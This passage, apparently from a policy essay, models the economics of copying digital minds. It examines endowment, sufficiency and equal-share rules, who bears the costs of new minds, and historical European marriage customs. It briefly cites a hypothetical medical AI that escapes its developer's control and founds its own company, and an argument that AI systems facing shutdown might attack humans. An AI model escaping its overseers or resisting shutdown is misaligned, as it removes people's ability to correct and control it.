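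Such creators would need to be very rich, since each copy costs them 20. With 100 million minds, total resource rent in the numerical example is 100 million a year, enough to endow 5 million more minds, or 5% of the population. The supply of property also sets a limit, because that same rent is just enough to pay each of the 100 million minds an income of 1. If resources were the only property, nothing would be left to endow another mind, so wages would fall below 1 only if creators could draw on wealth from elsewhere.

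The other two versions rank differently for these creators. A strictly enforced expected-wage test forbids them to add a mind once the wage falls to 1, however much they want one. A one-year deposit lets anyone with savings of 1 add a mind that can't support itself. At a wage of 0.9, the mind's money would run out after about 14 years, as the reckless family's did, or after one year if it found no work. So where many people want copies for their own sake, the deposit rule could leave minds poorer than the expected-wage test, which requires no money.

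Profit-seeking creators can also leave minds worse off than the formula suggests, because they decide based on the wage they expect. If demand for labour later halves, the wage under the permanent-fund rule drops from 2 to 1. Nobody makes new copies for profit at that wage, but the 25 million existing minds still compete for work.

### Who owns a mind's wages?

If the endowment K is zero, the share that creators recapture does not affect the wage, as long as that share is above zero. If K is positive, a smaller share raises the wage, because creators need a higher wage to recover the same endowment.

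| Share recaptured (s) | Expected-wage test | One-year deposit | Permanent fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 (100 million minds) | 1.05 (91 million) | 2.00 (25 million) |
| 50% | 1.00 (100 million) | 1.10 (83 million) | 3.00 (11 million) |
| 10% | 1.00 (100 million) | 1.50 (44 million) | No copying for profit |

In the last case, copying would be profitable only at a wage above 11, and the wage starts at 10.

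Under present law the share is 100%. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are property, so a company owns all of its AI's time and all the money it makes. A mind that is property can't own anything, so an endowment that a company "gives" it would still belong to the company. K is then zero under all three versions of the rule, and the wage falls to running cost. An endowment rule can't help digital minds until the law lets them hold property.

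Salib and Goldstein propose to protect humans by giving AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They think an AI system that expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it has nothing to lose by attacking, and that letting it trade and keep the proceeds would give it something to lose.

Property rights would lower s by letting a mind keep its endowment and earnings, but contract rights could raise s again by letting the mind sell its future earnings. In a shorter essay, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI companies might receive a share of their creations' earnings, so that the companies still have a reason to build them. If the law required no endowment, even a 10% share would bring the wage down to running cost.

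They oppose a right for AI systems to reproduce because they worry that huge numbers of coordinating copies would no longer have a reason to keep the peace with humans. Denying that right would stop minds from copying themselves, but companies could still copy them, and the entry condition requires only that companies compete for profit.

Other proposals go further in letting minds refuse work. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi suggests that AI systems should have the right to earn wages, to hold any kind of property, to make contracts and not to be forced to do tasks. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of self-ownership. A mind that can stop working has some bargaining power over its creator's share, but not much if it must work to pay for its hardware. A permanent fund would help,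 because a mind with a guaranteed income of 1 can refuse a bad offer and keep running.

A legally free mind could still owe its creator nearly everything it earns. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) imagines a medical AI system that escapes the control of the firm that built it and sets up its own company. Its diagnostic software depends completely on the firm's patents, so the firm can reclaim essentially all the value the new company produces. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think the law might need to limit individual AI systems' freedom to sell valuable intellectual property they embody, since otherwise nobody would pay to train them. If a mind's skills count as its creator's intellectual property, the creator's share of the mind's earnings could be close to 100% even without a loan.

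### Can a mind refuse a debt from before it existed?

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt trace the problem with human children to a missing market. Parents and children might both gain if the child promised to repay the cost of having it, but an unborn child can't sign a contract, and once born it has no reason to. Emulations come closer to solving this because the original can agree to the loan before copying, and the copy will remember agreeing. The law would still have to decide whether the agreement binds the copy, since the original made it too.

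If the law let copies cancel such debts, copies could keep endowments that their creators had only lent them. Suppose 30% of copies keep the 20. The creator then loses an average of 0.3 a year in interest per copy, and copying stops at a wage of 1.3 instead of 1. If every copy kept it, copying would stop at a wage of 2, as it does when the fund is a gift.

Lenders would look for ways to avoid this. Hanson suggests they might refuse loans to any emulation if a copy from its family had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. Either would lead relatives to pressure a copy that wanted to cancel its debt. Hanson notes that the law would have to allow these arrangements, so lawmakers could forbid them.

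In a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a clan will pay for its members' training and marketing in return for a fraction of their wages. A copy that owes its clan 10% of its wage must earn at least 1.11 times its running cost to cover that cost. Hanson therefore expects such contracts, if enforced, to keep wages above running cost, because clans that fail to recover their expenses go bankrupt.

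A commenter objects that contracts don't enforce themselves. A copy that must choose between deletion and working for less than the clan allows will break its contract, and copies of that one defector will bring the wage down to the hardware cost. Both sides could be right about different stages. A defector can undercut a clan that has already paid for the training, but clans that expect this won't pay to train anyone for the next job. Even where the contracts hold, the extra 0.11 goes to the clan, and Hanson concedes that it isn't obvious how a clan would spend it.

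The right to refuse a debt would also protect fewer minds than it seems to. Lenders would choose minds that never use it, and those minds would soon be the majority. Bostrom and Shulman think AI systems capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they don't think consent is enough, because if there is demand for compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind can copy itself until its copies form "an enormous exploited underclass". A right that a mind can give up would therefore do little to reduce recapture. To have much effect, the law would have to guarantee each mind some part of its wages that it cannot sign away.

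### The case for letting creators recapture more

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt regard low recapture as a problem. In their model, when the law requires parents to leave their children more than they would choose to, too few children are born, and an arrangement with more people could make some existing people better off without harming any others. The extra children also gain if their lives are better than not existing.

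Hanson argues that copying emulations raises total wealth. Ordinary people who own shares in firms that lend to emulations could therefore gain more from repayments than they lose in wages, which gives them a reason to want small endowments and enforceable debts.

The numerical example supports the claim about total wealth. With 100 million minds, output is 200 million a year and running costs are 100 million, which leaves 100 million, the most that any population size leaves. The permanent-fund rule results in 25 million minds and leaves only 75 million after running costs. By this measure, requiring no endowment is the most productive policy.

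But without an endowment, all 100 million goes to the owners of resources. Under the permanent-fund rule, the minds have 25 million a year between them after paying for their hardware, and everyone else has 50 million.

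## Would requiring enough for a decent life stop the fall in incomes?

A permanent fund of 20 keeps a mind running but pays for nothing else. A sufficiency rule requires the creator to provide enough for the mind to live decently as well. Such a rule can stop incomes from falling to running cost, but where they settle depends on how lawmakers define "enough" and how that definition changes as hardware gets cheaper.

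### What counts as enough?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* that it is morally important for everyone to have enough, but that economic equality doesn't matter in itself. Once everyone has enough, it is "of no moral consequence" that some have more. Philosophers call such views sufficientarian. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. The amount can therefore differ from person to person, depending on their aims and circumstances, as *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* (2016) notes.

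Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, defend a version that depends less on what people happen to want. In their view, people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, such as health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful relationships and political freedom. Each area has its own threshold, and plenty in one can't make up for a shortage in another. They imagine a country, Squandaria, where some citizens lack health care or education. Its citizens are as happy as those of its neighbour, but only because they have superb opportunities for counting blades of grass. They conclude that Squandaria is less just than its neighbour, because nobody needs grass-counting for a successful life.

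Much of their list would apply to an emulation, because it has a human mind. Enough for a decent life would have to include running time that doesn't depend on next month's wage, some leisure, and the freedom to turn down work. An endowment could pay for these three, though money can't secure some other items on the list, such as political freedom. The endowment might not need to be very large because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, virtual goods that meet a digital mind's needs usually cost less than the housing and transport that meet the same needs for humans.

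### An endowment of 80

Suppose lawmakers decide that a decent life takes an income of 4 a year, including 1 for hardware. At 5% interest, the creator has to provide an endowment of 80. A creator who recaptures everything above running cost then stops copying when the wage falls to

w = c + rK = 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 5

There are 4 million minds at that point. If the law counts debts and lets each mind keep its running cost out of its wage, a working mind gets 1 in wages and 4 in interest, for an income of 5. A mind without work gets only the 4 in interest. The rule also helps workers who never received an endowment. Humans who need 5 a year could still earn it, whereas under free entry the wage would fall to 1.

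The freedom to refuse work could raise the wage further. A mind that receives 4 a year without working gains only 1 by working full time for its creator, so many minds would refuse. If a fifth of new minds refused, creators would need a wage of 6 to recover the interest on all the endowments. Creators could instead offer workers a bigger share of what they earn above their running cost. If creators kept only half, copying would stop once the wage fell to 9. If they kept less than about 44%, copying would be unprofitable even at the starting wage of 10.

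People who want copies for their own sake don't need to earn back the endowments, so only their wealth limits how many they make. The population can't exceed total wealth divided by 80, the legal minimum endowment. At the start of the numerical example, 1 million minds own resources that yield 10 million a year. At 5% interest, those resources are worth 200 million, or 200 per mind. More minds make the resources more valuable, but even if the owners give away as much as they can in endowments, the population stops growing at 6.25 million, when the resources are worth 500 million and every mind owns exactly 80.

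At that point the wage is 4, and each mind also has 4 in interest, so a mind whose creator takes nothing has an income of 8. If creators could draw on wealth from elsewhere, the population would keep growing and the wage would keep falling, but the interest would still be 4. (This holds only as long as minds don't spend or lose the endowment. If interest rates halved, the law would also have to require 160, so it makes more sense to specify the income than the sum.)

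A sufficiency rule therefore raises incomes at the Malthusian equilibrium but doesn't prevent that equilibrium. If every mind became twice as productive, the profit-driven wage would jump from 5 to 10, then fall back to 5 as the population grew to 16 million. As with Clark's better plough, the improvement would support a larger population at the old standard of living.

### Who pays for the new mind?

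In the LessWrong thread *niknoble's Shortform*, a commenter argues that people should have to set aside the necessary resources before they create anyone. Only the creators' shares of resources would then shrink, which would remove the incentive to multiply at other people's expense.

That is correct for property but not for wages. When the population grows from 1 million to 4 million, creators provide all the endowments, but every existing worker's wage still falls from 10 to 5, even if that worker never copied itself.

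Still, it matters a great deal that creators pay rather than the public. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if a tax-funded basic income were shared equally with digital minds, rapid copying would soon exhaust the budget and push the payment below what a human needs, towards what a digital mind needs to survive. Guaranteeing 100 million minds 4 a year each would cost 400 million a year, twice what those minds and all the resources produce.

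### What the floor costs

A higher floor means fewer minds and less output. The table assumes that creators copy for profit and recapture everything above running cost.

| Guaranteed income | Endowment | Wage when copying stops | Number of minds | Total output | Output after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 25 million | 100 million | 75 million |
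| 2 | 40 | 3 | 11 million | 67 million | 56 million |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 4 million | 40 million | 36 million |
| 9 | 180 | 10 | 1 million | 20 million | 19 million |

With an endowment of 80, output is 40 million instead of the 200 million under free entry, and there are 96 million fewer minds. Whether it is bad that those minds never live is a separate moral question. Resource owners lose the most, because their rent is 20 million a year instead of 100 million.

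Sufficientarians disagree about how much such losses matter. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, distinguishes two versions of the view. In one, helping those below the threshold takes absolute priority, so no gain to rich resource owners could justify leaving a mind below it. In the other, their claims get extra weight, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them.

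Critics also object that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Timmer replies that a threshold can belong to the most plausible theory of justice even if no fact about human nature determines where it lies. Even if this answers the philosophical objection, lawmakers would still have to pick a number, and small differences matter. Raising the guaranteed income from 4 to 5 would reduce the population from 4 million to 2.8 million.

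### Would a minimum wage do the same?

Employers would also hire 4 million minds if the minimum wage were 5. Hanson accepted in a Gizmodo interview that minimum wage laws could force wages up, although he saw a drawback for the places that passed them. But a minimum wage gives a new mind no property and protects only minds that have jobs.

It might also encourage people to create unemployed minds. Suppose nobody has to provide an endowment, a mind must be running to apply for a job, and employers choose applicants at random. If a job pays 5 and a mind costs 1 to run, creating another applicant is profitable as long as its chance of getting a job is better than one in five. People keep creating minds until there are 20 million for 4 million jobs. The 16 million without work have no income, and running all the minds costs 20 million, which is the entire wage bill.

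The employed minds might not benefit either. If creators can take everything above running cost, each creator takes 4 of the 5 and the mind keeps 1. Under the sufficiency rule, the creator still takes 4 but has given up an endowment that pays the mind the same amount.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* describes a risk that both policies share. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which spread when new land made labour scarce. Landowners have little reason to enslave a peasant if a free worker costs barely more than food and housing, but a strong one once free wages rise. Likewise, if emulations cost $10 a year and earn $100, people will be tempted to run stolen copies in secret and torture them into working. Hanson would prefer to let wages fall to near subsistence. With an endowment of 80, a hidden copy would earn its owner 4 a year, and under free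 entry it would earn nothing.

Any rule that keeps wages high does have this cost, but Hanson's solution prevents slavery by making free minds almost as poor as slaves. The strength of the objection depends on how well governments could detect hidden copies.

### Minds that need very little

If "enough" means whatever a particular mind needs, creators can save money by making minds that need less. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a certain red button at least once. Such a mind arguably needs only its running cost, so its creator would owe it an endowment of 20 instead of 80.

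Copying such minds would stay profitable until the wage fell to 2. Minds with ordinary needs would then also have to accept 2, just as the other lawyers in Hanson's example had to match the cheapest one.

Lawmakers could try to count only reasonable preferences. Some philosophers exclude the wish to spend one's life counting blades of grass, or require that people endorse their own desires. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such conditions would be much of an obstacle. A designer could give a mind normal desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and a virtual world that easily satisfies them.

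Creators could get a similar result without designing anything, by choosing which humans to copy. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Under a needs-based rule, such people would be cheaper to copy as well as more willing to work.

An objective list like Axelsen and Nielsen's blocks some of these tricks. By their standard, a workaholic who can't afford to refuse a job lacks something important, however much they enjoy it. But the list describes what human lives have in common, so it is easier to apply to an emulation than to a mind built without any need for company or rest.

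Lawmakers could instead regulate the design of the mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and signal that they want to leave their situation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related point that when AI systems shape people's preferences, it matters whether those people have real options and can revise their goals, not only whether they get what they appear to want. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

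Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive. They think it isn't generally wrong to give an AI system specific motivations, but that people should try not to create minds that will probably have miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They want regulation to cover minds that would have bad lives because of how they are built or how others would treat them. An endowment can't help a mind whose misery is built in, so a sufficiency rule would still need some limits on design.

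There is also an economic reason to require the same endowment for every mind. Suppose a mind really is happy with an income of 1. An extra 3 a year might do nothing for it, but requiring its creator to provide the full 80 keeps the wage at 5 for everyone else. A needs-based rule accounts only for the endowment's benefit to the new mind, not its effect on other workers.

### How should lawmakers update the minimum?

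A fixed minimum can also become outdated. Lawmakers could set the minimum as a fixed basket of goods, a multiple of running cost, or a share of some measure of income. The table compares these choices with a needs-based rule for minds that need only their hardware. Every rule except the needs-based one gives a wage of 5 today. As before, creators recapture everything above running cost, so the wage is also a working mind's total income.

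| What the endowment must pay each year | Wage today | Wage if running cost halves | Wage if minds become twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed basket of goods worth 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Four times running cost | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 40% of average income | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| One ten-millionth of total output | 5 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| The needs of a mind that wants only to run | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Defining the minimum in terms of hardware is risky because computing keeps getting cheaper. If a dollar bought 30% more computation every year and running cost fell to match, an endowment set at four times the running cost would provide 4 a year at first but only about 0.29 after ten years. That would still buy as much computation as before, so a mind that wanted only computation would be no worse off. But it could afford far less of anything whose price hadn't fallen, such as land or perhaps a robot body.

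A fixed basket avoids this problem, but minds on the minimum don't share in economic growth. When productivity doubles, they still have 5, while total resource rent rises from 20 million to 80 million. A strict sufficientarian might not mind, since everyone still has enough. But Axelsen and Nielsen point out that for some goods, having less than others means not having enough. If aristocrats get two votes each, a commoner's single vote counts for less and marks the commoner as inferior.

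Running speed might be a similar good for digital minds. Hanson expects that communities of emulations would find it economical to standardise on faster speeds as their share of the economy grew. An income of 4 pays for at most four times normal speed. If everyone else ran at ten times normal speed, a mind on the minimum could barely take part in a conversation.

Tying the endowment to average income looks like the obvious remedy, but it fails in the table because copying lowers the average. In the numerical example, average income is twice the wage, so 40% of it is 0.8w. Copying stops when

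w = c + 0.8w

which gives w = 5c. The wage ends up at five times running cost however productive the minds are, exactly as it does when the endowment must pay four times running cost.

How far the wage falls also depends on the percentage chosen. If the endowment must pay 25% of average income, the wage falls to twice running cost, and at 45% it stops at ten times running cost. At 50%, the endowment must pay as much as the wage, so creators can never make a profit. An equal share of the resources would also pay half of average income, so at that level the sufficiency rule becomes an equal-share rule.

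If the required endowment is tied to total output, each new mind makes the next one more expensive to create, because copying raises total output. Minds on the minimum then gain from better technology, and their wage nearly doubles when productivity doubles. But with these numbers, profit-driven copying could never take the population above 5 million, however productive the minds became, so in practice the rule would work much like a quota on births.

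## Would requiring an equal share stop it?

An equal-share rule entitles each new mind to as much wealth as the average mind holds. Whether this protects anyone's income depends on who has to provide that wealth. If everyone contributes, each copy makes all the existing minds a little poorer, including those that never copied themselves. If only the creator pays, the others keep their property.

### The common pool and the creator's purse

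In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes this argument with a simple model of clans that start with different amounts of property and choose how much to save and reproduce. Some clans spend everything, and their members have to live on wages or die. Others invest but reproduce without limit, until their members are so poor that they die almost as fast as they multiply. A third group adds members more slowly than its capital grows, so each member gets richer. Without redistribution, this third group can stay rich whatever the others do, but if it has to support the prolific clans' new members, everyone moves towards subsistence.

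*Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's summary, presents payment by the parents as a solution, but Bostrom claims only that private property might give partial protection. A small example shows why.

Suppose 1,000 minds own 1,000 units of wealth each, and one unit is just enough to keep one mind running indefinitely. Total wealth stays at 1 million units, and for now nobody earns wages. Ten of the minds want as many copies of themselves as possible, and the other 990 want none.

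If every new mind can claim an equal share from a common pool, the ten lose almost nothing each time they make a copy. But everyone's share falls to 500 units when there are 2,000 minds and to 100 when there are 10,000. Copying can continue until there are 1 million minds with one unit each, so the ten, who were 1% of the original population, can reduce the other 990 to the bare minimum.

If creators have to supply the minimum themselves, the ten can spread their combined 10,000 units over 10,000 minds, including themselves. The other 990 keep their 1,000 units each, and the population stops growing at 10,990.

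This is much better for the 990, but 91% of all minds now own a single unit. Average wealth is about 91 units, yet the typical mind is at subsistence, so this is still a Malthusian equilibrium. Making creators pay protects the bystanders' property but doesn't make the copies richer. A comment under the online discussion *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* makes a similar point about countries. Strong security might keep the median income high in nations that limit their populations, but this would not guarantee a high median for the world.

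A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* notices a conflict in what many people want. They would like people without capital to receive some, and they dislike the prospect of a vast population with lives barely worth living. But continual redistribution away from groups that limit their fertility leads to such a population.

### How copies exhaust a basic income

A tax-funded basic income is a common pool, as poor relief was in earlier centuries, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that copies could exhaust one. Suppose a government divides 10 million a year among 1,000 humans, who each get 10,000 and need 5,000 to live. One digital mind that costs 100 a year to run then becomes eligible, and the number of copies doubles every week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 of them, and the payment has dropped below 5,000. After seventeen weeks it is below 100, too little to run even the copies.

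The government could instead spend the money where it does the most good. That would be worse for the humans, because the 5,000 that supports one human for a year would support fifty digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom describe a choice between a year of life for a digital mind and a day for a human. They see two ways to avoid this. A society could favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, restrict copying in ways that would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans, or do both.

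Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect state child support to collapse in the same way. They would rather make creators meet conditions in advance than risk vast numbers of minds that receive only what they need to keep working.

A common pool also attracts creators who want only money. In the numerical example, 100 million minds that own the resources equally each receive 1 a year in rent and 1 in wages. That income is safe only if newcomers have no claim on the rent. If each new mind automatically gets an equal share, it brings in 2 a year and costs 1 to run. Creators who can take the difference keep making copies until there are 400 million minds, each receiving 0.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent, just enough to cover its running cost.

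Average income has then fallen to running cost, as Bostrom predicted in 2004, although nobody has had to support copies at a loss.

### An equal share from the creator

Now suppose the creator has to provide the equal share. In the thousand-minds example, the first copy is the 1,001st mind, so the creator owes it 1,000,000 / 1,001, or about 999 units, and keeps about 1.

The copy is well off, but its creator is now as poor as a copy would be under a subsistence-only rule. An emulation might not mind this much, because the copy remembers being the creator and now has the fortune. The next day the copy can do the same, passing on all but a few units, so the rule protects each copy only until it becomes a creator.

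If the ten families take turns doing this, they have to stop at about 3,170 minds, because the next creator couldn't keep even 1 unit after paying. About 2,170 minds then own between 1 and 10 units. Each family also has one rich member who owns a little over 300 units.

They stop making copies because they need to keep 1 unit, not because of the equal-share rule. With total wealth W and N minds, the next copy costs W/(N + 1). Somebody always owns at least the average, W/N, which is slightly more, and so can afford another copy if they can live on wages afterwards. The required share falls as the population grows, and the rule sets no floor. A fixed threshold like the one in a sufficiency rule would set one.

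Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the creator to keep an equal share too. A creator with wealth h then needs

h ≥ 2W / (N + 1)

or about twice the average. In the example this is 1,998 units, and nobody has more than 1,000, so nobody can make a copy.

| Who pays for a copy, and how much | Number of minds when copying stops | Wealth in the ten copying families | Wealth of each of the other 990 |
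|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays an equal share, from a common pool | 1 million | 1 each | 1 |
| The creator pays the running minimum | 10,990 | 1 each | 1,000 |
| The creator pays an equal share and keeps at least 1 | About 3,170 | Mostly between 1 and 10 each | 1,000 |
| The creator pays an equal share and keeps one too | 1,000 | 1,000 each | 1,000 |

The last version prevents the fall in wealth completely, but in a perfectly equal society no mind can ever afford to create another on its own. If everyone's wealth rises tenfold, so does the price of a copy. Pooling doesn't help much. Two minds have 2,000 units between them but need 2,997 for three shares, and even 999 minds acting together are about one unit short. A new mind can be created only if all 1,000 contribute, which leaves everyone with about 999 units.

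The rule allows more copying in an unequal society. Suppose the same million units belong to 100 rich minds with 5,500 each and 900 poor ones with 500 each. Each rich mind has well over twice the average, so it can start copying. If the members of each rich family pool their wealth, they can continue until there are about 2,000 minds and the average has dropped to 500, the amount each poor mind already had. If the poor owned nothing, the rule would set no limit. Because the rule is based on an average, it is weakest where many minds are already poor.

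When some people save, they can also prevent others from reproducing. If the 990 in the original example doubled their wealth, the average would rise to 1,990. The ten would have the same wealth as before, but they could no longer afford even one equal share, so they could not reproduce.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way to let a growing society add minds without making anyone poorer. Creators would normally have to set aside enough for the new mind to live adequately without further transfers, which amounts to a sufficiency rule. The law could also allow occasional "free" progeny while the economy grew, as long as the population grew no faster. If the thousand minds' wealth grew by 3% in a year, they could add 30 newcomers with 1,000 units each. The newcomers would receive all the growth, so everyone else's holdings would stay the same. This is a common pool with a quota, so somebody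 would have to decide who got the 30 places.

Lawmakers could also require creators to split their wealth equally with their copies, as they might have to split their votes. The first copy and its creator would then have 500 units each. But they could keep splitting until the ten families had 10,000 members with one unit each, so an equal split gives no more protection in the end than requiring only the bare minimum.

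### Equal shares when copies earn wages

The thousand minds do no work, but most creators in the forecasts want a copy for its earnings. Requiring an equal share can deter these creators strongly or very weakly, depending on how much of the economy's output goes to owners of wealth.

Let y be output per mind and β the fraction of output that owners receive. A copy earns a wage of (1 − β)y, and the equal share that its creator gives away would have paid βy a year. If c is the running cost and the creator recaptures everything above it, making another copy is profitable as long as

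(1 − β)y − c > βy

Copying therefore stops when the wage has fallen to

w = c(1 − β) / (1 − 2β)

| Fraction of output that goes to owners | Wage when copying stops, with a running cost of 1 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.75 |
| 40% | 3.00 |
| 50% or more | No copying for profit |

In the numerical example, owners receive half of output, so nobody can profit from copying. But Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources now account for less than 5% of income. If that share stayed constant, giving each copy an equal share of the resources would leave the wage only 6% above running cost. The endowment would be cheap to provide because the resources would be worth little compared with the copy's labour.

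But crowding would probably raise this fraction. Copying for profit must stop before owners receive half of output, because beyond that point the endowment costs more than the copy could ever earn. The wage may already have fallen far by then.

### Who should bear the cost of a new claimant?

Political philosophers have debated a similar question about human children, who also arrive with claims on other people's resources. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, describes a "pro-sharing" camp that would spread the costs of children across society and an "anti-sharing" camp that would charge particular people, usually the parents. These costs include what justice will entitle the children to as adults, so an equal share of wealth would be one of them.

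Eric Rakowski, whom Elford quotes, objects to sharing because "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". He thinks two people who decide to have a child shouldn't be able to reduce everyone else to less than a fair share. Casal and Williams likewise think transfers to children should ideally come only from their parents' shares. Either view would protect the 990, and the number of copies would depend on how much the ten owned and how much they owed each copy. Casal and Williams allow, however, that parents may not be imposing costs when their children benefit others. That could justify sharing the costs of copies that work, which would permit many more of them.

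Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, considers a case very close to digital copying. If people could clone millions of offspring whose lives were barely worth living, and those offspring had equal rights, meeting their claims would impoverish everyone. Vallentyne concludes that procreators must cover the cost that their children's claims to equality impose on others.

However, he doesn't think parents owe the child itself an average start in life. If the best they can offer is a good life with below-average prospects, the child is still better off than if it had never existed. Parents owe their children only prospects that make life worth living, and they owe it to other people to cover any further costs. A creator could therefore make a copy with poor prospects as long as it covered the cost of whatever help the copy was then entitled to. If equality entitled the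 copy to the full average, making it would cost as much as under an equal-share rule. If people had only a limited duty to promote equality, creators would owe less and could make more copies.

Vallentyne admits that a charge on procreators is harder on the poor. He replies that people who started with worse prospects than average are entitled to help that takes this burden into account, but people who became poor through their own choices are not.

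Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that everyone's rights to natural resources entitle them to an unconditional initial capital sum. This entitlement alone doesn't settle how many people there should be. If copies had the same right and the sums came from a fixed stock, each sum would shrink as the number of copies grew. Elford counts Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, among the defenders of charging parents. Charging the creators of copies in the same way would keep their neighbours from paying for that growth.

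In *Children as negative externalities*, the philosopher Serena Olsaretti examines several justifications for making parents pay the full cost and finds that they fail. Part of her objection, as Elford explains it, is that being responsible for a choice doesn't settle which consequences a person must bear, so any particular charge needs a further argument. For example, a reckless motorcyclist who crashes might owe the hospital for treatment, but passers-by aren't entitled to take the motorcycle.

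Elford adds that sharing the costs need not be unfair if everyone has an equal opportunity to become a parent. People without children may end up worse off, but they could have imposed the same costs on others. By this standard, the common pool in the thousand-minds example might be fair, since everyone had the same chance to make copies and everyone ended up with one unit. Elford doesn't defend such an outcome, but argues that the case for charging parents needs more than fairness between people. With copies, that case could rest on how poor a common pool would leave everyone.

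A rule about individual consumption wouldn't prevent that poverty either. In *My Child Whose Emissions*, Olsaretti (2025) distinguishes having a child from exceeding one's own fair carbon budget, and argues that having a child is wrong only in special circumstances, if at all. Similarly, a million copies could each live within an equal share of the resources, because each share gets smaller as the number of copies grows.

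### Why paying for a copy does not compensate rival workers

A creator who gives its copy a full equal share still pays nothing to the workers who now have to compete with that copy. A sufficiency rule wouldn't compensate those workers either.

In the numerical example, with 1 million minds, one more adds 10 a year to output and earns 10. Its arrival lowers everyone's wage by 0.000005 a year, so the existing workers lose 5 a year between them. Resource owners gain the same 5, because more minds now compete to use the same land, energy and materials. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a side effect on other people that works through prices. The other workers receive none of the extra rent and none of the endowment, which goes to the copy.

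The loss is tiny for one copy but large for 3 million. The table shows what happens when the population grows from 1 million to 4 million, depending on what a mind owns. In the first and last rows, creators pay for their own copies.

| An existing mind that makes no copies | Income with 1 million minds | Wage with 4 million minds | Rent with 4 million minds | Total income with 4 million minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
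| Keeps one-millionth of the resources | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Shares the resources equally with every newcomer | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Owns nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A mind that keeps its original share of the resources is better off after the copying, because the rent it receives rises by more than its wage falls. A worker without property loses half its income, as its wage falls from 10 a year to 5. If that worker also rented a plot of land, its rent would rise from 2 a year to 4, leaving it 1 to spend on everything else instead of 8.

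Philosophers don't usually count this kind of loss as an injustice. In Vallentyne's account, special duties to others cover only violations of their rights and the demands of equality. In Elford's example, Abi and Isobel have an equal opportunity to apply for a job. If Isobel applies after Abi, she lowers Abi's chances but does not treat her unfairly.

Copying makes that example less reassuring. Isobel can apply only once, but a copyable rival could send a thousand equally qualified applicants. Abi could do the same only if she could afford the copies and was willing to make them, and a biological human couldn't.

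A law could require creators to compensate the workers they harm. In the numerical example, an extra copy always reduces the other workers' combined earnings by half of what the copy earns. If creators had to pay them that amount and owed no endowment, copying would stop at a wage of 2, with 25 million minds, just as it would if a single family controlled the whole labour supply.

The government could instead tax the resource owners, since they gain what the workers lose. This would be less of a deterrent to copying and would allow more output. In either case, the payments would have to go only to workers who were there before the copying began. If every new copy could also claim payments, the payments would become another common pool.

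## Did past laws requiring means before marriage keep incomes up?

For centuries, many Europeans had to be able to support a family before they could start one. This was mostly a custom in north-western Europe, but in parts of Germany and Austria it became law, and a local council could forbid a couple to marry because they were too poor. For a few decades, England did nearly the opposite and paid poor labourers extra if they had large families.

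### The custom of marrying late

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal described what historians call the European marriage pattern. West of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, women typically married in their mid-twenties, and roughly one in ten never married. Three-quarters of western European women were still single at 25, according to the encyclopedia article *The European Marriage Pattern*. New couples set up their own households instead of moving in with parents. They needed their own funds to do this, and many people couldn't marry because they had none (De Moor and Van Zanden 2009).

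English law did not require couples to have means before marrying, and girls could legally marry at 12 and boys at 14. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *How the West “Invented” Fertility Restriction*, estimate that the custom of waiting still reduced births by about a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries.

Their figures for England show where the third comes from. In the seventeenth century, a woman who was married from age 20 to 44 had 7.6 children on average. English women married at about 25, which removed a fifth of those years, and 17.5% never married. If births were spread evenly over a marriage, the average woman had

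7.6 × 0.8 × 0.825 ≈ 5.0

children, about a third fewer than if every woman had married at 20.

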